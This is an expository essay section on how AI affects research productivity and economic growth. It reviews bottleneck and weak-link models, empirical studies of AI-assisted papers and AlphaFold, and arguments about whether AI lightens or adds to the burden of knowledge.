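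In Benjamin Jones's model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the effect of AI depends on how strong the bottlenecks are, what share of research tasks AI can do, and how well it does them. With his main setting for bottlenecks, the model works like the example in which the team moves its money. About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If machines became infinitely good at all the tasks this pays for, research would be only 2.25 times as fast. If they became infinitely good at only half of those tasks, because the rest need things like telescopes, materials and buildings, research would be 1.44 times as fast.

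AI can achieve much more by taking over tasks that people do now. If it were infinitely good at them, taking over a quarter of human research tasks would make progress up to four times as fast, and taking over 90% would make it up to 225 times as fast. To make progress ten times as fast, AI would have to take over about half of these tasks, no matter how intelligent it was. Jones concludes that doing more of the tasks matters more than doing a few of them very well.

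These numbers depend on how strong the bottlenecks are. Benjamin Jones bases his main setting partly on his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of fields and found a similar figure for the typical one. However, that study measured how the abilities of people in a team combine, and machines might combine with people differently. He also points out that a computer can run in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. One reason, according to Charles Jones in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), is that people still have to decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test.

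The answer also varies by field. Nearly all the work in pure mathematics and software is thinking, so very capable AI could speed it up enormously. Drug development and particle physics need many experiments, so the same AI might speed them up only modestly. Even modest gains compound, though. Benjamin Jones calculates that if annual growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6%, people would be about 50 times as rich in 150 years as they are today.

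### Weak links in the wider economy

Faster research in a few fields may not do much for growth if slower tasks elsewhere in the economy hold it back. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the slowest tasks "weak links". They estimate that if the United States had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, it would have lost 87% of its productivity growth since then, even if existing machines had kept improving.

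They also ask what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at cognitive work that accounts for a third of the economy. With bottlenecks as strong as in Benjamin Jones's main case, output would rise by 50%. His figure of 2.25 for research is higher because he lets money move to the remaining tasks, while this calculation holds everything else fixed. With the stronger bottlenecks that Jones and Tonetti prefer, output would rise by only 18%.

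Automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth accelerates over time. Agrawal and colleagues report that in the January 2026 version of the paper, output is only 4% above its previous trend after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, Balsinde (2026) says that weak links delay explosive growth by about 75 years.

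Their March version gives a much wider range. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, income per person is 13% above trend in 2060. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, annual growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, but the result shows how heavily the forecast depends on the speed of automation.

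That speed is hard to measure. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list tasks and estimate when each was automated, which they call a "heroic measurement". On their main estimate, machines across US business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that figure drops to 0.1 points. Jones and Tonetti warn in the March version that their numbers may change.

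In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks weak links largely explain why economists expect so much less growth than AI researchers do. The timing of automation also matters. According to Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, as of July, had growth reaching 13% in 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

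## Has AI lightened the burden so far?

If AI were lightening the burden of knowledge, the trends that Benjamin Jones documented should slow or reverse. Researchers would face a smaller penalty for changing fields, make their first discoveries at a younger age and need fewer specialist colleagues. Research productivity should also improve. An increase in the number of papers would not be enough evidence, because a tool that only speeds up writing would have the same effect.

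The most direct measures are too old to show whether AI has lightened the burden. Jones's records of inventors' ages come from the last quarter of the twentieth century, and the latest pivot-penalty curve he showed is for the 2010s. The newest AI has also had little time to spread. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study by Trišović and colleagues, who found that about 0.9% of papers in 2024 used foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots. The median model that scientists adopted was one twenty-sixth the size of the median model released that year. Other studies from 2025 and 2026 measure team size, career speed and the range of knowledge that researchers use.

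### Smaller teams and earlier leadership

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares papers that use AI with papers that do not. The version *Nature* published in 2026 covers 41.3 million natural science papers going back to 1980. The researchers trained a language model to recognise AI papers from their titles and abstracts, and its labels agreed well with human experts' labels. The model classified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, as using AI.

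Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Teams on AI papers averaged about 5.6 people instead of 6.9. Junior scientists who used AI took 7.3 years to lead a project, compared with 8.7 years for the others. (Hao and colleagues count the last-named author as the leader.)

A lighter burden would produce smaller teams and earlier leadership, but this kind of AI could also produce them by saving labour. Much of it was conventional machine learning, which finds patterns in data. A biologist who uses it to sort images of cells saves labour without learning any more of the literature. The number of junior scientists per team fell by 31%, while the number of established ones fell by only 11%. Juniors do much of the experimental work and data analysis, so AI may be replacing their labour more than anyone's specialist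 knowledge. The career comparison also excludes scientists who were still publishing after 2022, so it cannot show the effect of chatbots.

AI users may also have been more productive to begin with. Well-funded laboratories can afford both more projects and more computing. Because anyone with an AI paper counts as a user, scientists who publish more are also more likely to be counted. Suppose 1% of papers used AI, at random. A scientist with three papers would have a 3% chance of being counted as a user, and one with thirty papers a 26% chance. Users would then look more productive even if AI did nothing. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained among scientists with similar early careers, but they accept that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

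### More papers, and wider reading

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied AI as a writing aid. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, and used the differences in wording to detect AI-assisted abstracts among 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to mid-2024. They counted an author as an adopter from the first flagged manuscript. The preprints came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which together cover most of the sciences. Adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, compared with similar authors who had not adopted AI.

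Following the same authors over time removes fixed differences between them, such as talent, but not differences in timing. A researcher who enters a busy period writes more manuscripts and so has more chances of being flagged as an AI user, which makes the busy period look like a result of AI. The method also misses authors who heavily edit the AI's wording.

Much of the gain probably comes from easier writing. Output rose by 43% to 89% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and by 24% to 46% for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Writing in a second language is a different obstacle from having too much to learn.

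The evidence on reading is more relevant to the burden of knowledge. In February 2023, Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Kusumegi and colleagues used arXiv visitors from Google as a comparison and found that visitors from Bing then opened books at a 26% higher rate, along with newer and less-cited papers. Authors who adopted AI also became 12% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer and slightly less cited. This is some evidence that AI helps researchers find knowledge they would have missed, which is what better access means in the 2018 model. It does not show that they understood the extra sources or discovered more because of them.

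Hao and colleagues, by contrast, found that AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. They used software that places papers on similar topics close together in a mathematical space, then measured how wide an area a sample of papers covered. AI papers covered 4.6% less area than other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that fewer of them built on one another's work.

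These findings are compatible because Kusumegi and colleagues measured what researchers read and cite, while Hao and colleagues measured what they work on. A hundred chemists could read more widely and still choose the same problem because it has the best data. Hao and colleagues found that AI use clusters where data are plentiful. Their 4.6% is a gap between two groups of papers. The effect on science as a whole would be tiny, because fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI.

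### What AlphaFold changed

Studies of a single tool avoid some of these problems because everyone in a field gets the tool at about the same time. AlphaFold is the best-studied example.

Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimentally determined protein structures at a 45% to 49% higher rate. Their publication rate rose by only 2.5%, and their laboratories' rate by 5.1%. Both increases are far smaller than the threefold difference between Hao and colleagues' two groups.

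Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that the rate at which researchers across the whole field determine structures by experiment had hardly changed. The most active laboratories may have been the first to use AlphaFold, or the extra structures from its users may have replaced work by others. But researchers did shift toward proteins with no known structure before AlphaFold. Basic research on these proteins rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on the rest, though early drug development had not yet made the same shift.

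*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* analyses 248,191 papers that use knowledge of protein structure and reports a similar shift towards understudied human genes. So AI does not always draw scientists towards well-explored topics. AlphaFold was trained on proteins with known structures, but its predictions were most useful for proteins whose structures were unknown.

The effect on teams depended on who led them. In *Responding to Advances in AI*, Cavalli studied academic laboratories that took part in CASP, a protein-prediction competition in which AlphaFold far outperformed its rivals in 2018. Laboratories led by generalists shrank, as one would expect if AI made some specialists unnecessary, but those led by specialists grew. Agrawal and colleagues write that the specialist leaders hired more biologists to check and interpret the predictions, but according to Cavalli's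 own summary, they hired computer scientists. For these laboratories, AI seems to have added a field that the team had to master.

### How AI could add to the burden

The simplest way AI could add to the burden is by producing more to read. Suppose 1,000 papers a year appear in a field and a researcher has time for 100 of them. If half the authors adopt AI and each writes 40% more, 1,200 papers appear, and the researcher's share falls from 10% to 8.3%. A tool that let the researcher cover 120 papers in the same time would bring the share back to 10%. The burden grows only if AI increases writing more than it increases reading.

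Sorting good papers from bad has also become harder. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in work without AI, but a lower chance in AI-assisted work. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Reviewers who can no longer use the writing as a rough guide have to spend longer on the substance. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely instead on authors' reputations, which would hurt the newcomers whom AI has helped.

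Summaries could save reading time but leave out something important. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, built a growth model around this trade-off. AI condenses the stock of knowledge into a smaller amount of "refined knowledge", and people use that to invent:

refined knowledge = stock of knowledge / level of AI

People lack material to combine when they have too little refined knowledge, and they cannot take it in when they have too much. In the model's formula, twice the ideal amount is exactly as bad as half of it. If the ideal is 100 pages, AI makes a researcher more productive by cutting 400 pages to 200, and again by cutting 200 to 100, but cutting 100 to 50 undoes that second gain.

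The stock of knowledge also grows, so the long-run result depends on how much refined knowledge people already have. If they have far too little, faster AI progress gives them more, because the stock grows by enough to outweigh the extra filtering. If they have too much, faster progress lightens their burden. Mi and colleagues call the case in between the "AI trap", where people have slightly less than the ideal amount and faster progress reduces it further, which lowers research productivity. Even in the trap, the economy grows faster in the long run, but only because a larger share of people work in research.

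Mi and colleagues illustrate the loss with grooves designed for space shuttle runways, which engineers later used to make highways less slippery. An AI tool built for road engineers might have discarded the runway research as irrelevant. The trap depends on AI discarding useful knowledge along with the rest. The formula assumes this, because better AI always leaves less material from a given stock. But a better tool might learn to keep the runway research. Mi and colleagues do not estimate whether any real field is in the trap.

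A third danger is that people stop learning. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, distinguish general knowledge, which a community shares, from knowledge of one's own situation. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an investor, who needs to know how stocks differ from bonds and how much risk to tolerate. People usually learn both kinds together, and add a little to general knowledge as they do. If AI gives them good personal advice, they have less reason to learn, and general knowledge shrinks.

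In the model, general knowledge vanishes only if both people cut their effort sharply when the benefit of learning falls and the AI's advice is more accurate than a certain threshold. More accurate advice can therefore leave people worse off in the end. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help and make this collapse less likely.

Agrawal and colleagues think something similar could happen in science if researchers left AI to propose explanations and eventually could not follow its reasoning. But a collapse is less likely in science than in investing, because investors add to general knowledge by accident, whereas scientists are paid to produce it and have journals for sharing it. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, human effort builds the shared stock of knowledge, but AI that makes its own discoveries could add to it too.

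### Does a proof need a human architect?

In March 2026, Agrawal and colleagues wrote that a mathematician must still be the "primary architect" of a proof, using intuition to guide AI through the enormous number of possible solutions. They divided the work into choosing a conjecture, finding an idea for the proof, designing its structure and checking it. Software already helps with the last two steps. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof generates proofs for competition-level problems, and Lean, a language for writing out proofs in full, lets a computer check every step.

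A failed attempt at a proof in Lean therefore uses only some computing time, which is the advantage Oettl saw in software. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that Lean might already be a reliable substitute for some peer review.

But fast checking is not enough to find a proof. If a proof had 50 steps and ten options at each, there would be 10^50 candidates to check. A computer that checked a billion a second would need about 10^41 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Someone or something has to guess which steps are promising, and Agrawal and colleagues give that job to the mathematician. AlphaProof must already do some of it for competition problems, since it could not find its proofs by blind trial. If an AI proves a well-known conjecture without a mathematician's guidance, that counts against their account of judgment, though the speed fits their account of testing.

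Such a proof would be weaker evidence that AI can choose good questions, because mathematicians have already decided that a well-known conjecture is important. Agrawal and colleagues also leave it to human reviewers to judge whether a correct proof is a worthwhile contribution. Mathematicians who want to build on a proof still have to understand it, and Lean can confirm that a step is valid without making it easier to learn.

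The history of the ARC puzzles, which Agrawal and colleagues recount, gives some reason to doubt their forecast that humans will keep their lead in judgment. In early 2024, top AI models struggled to exceed 9% on the first version. By the end of that year, OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5%, nearly as high as people. People had a wide lead again on the harder second version in 2025, but it had almost gone by January 2026.
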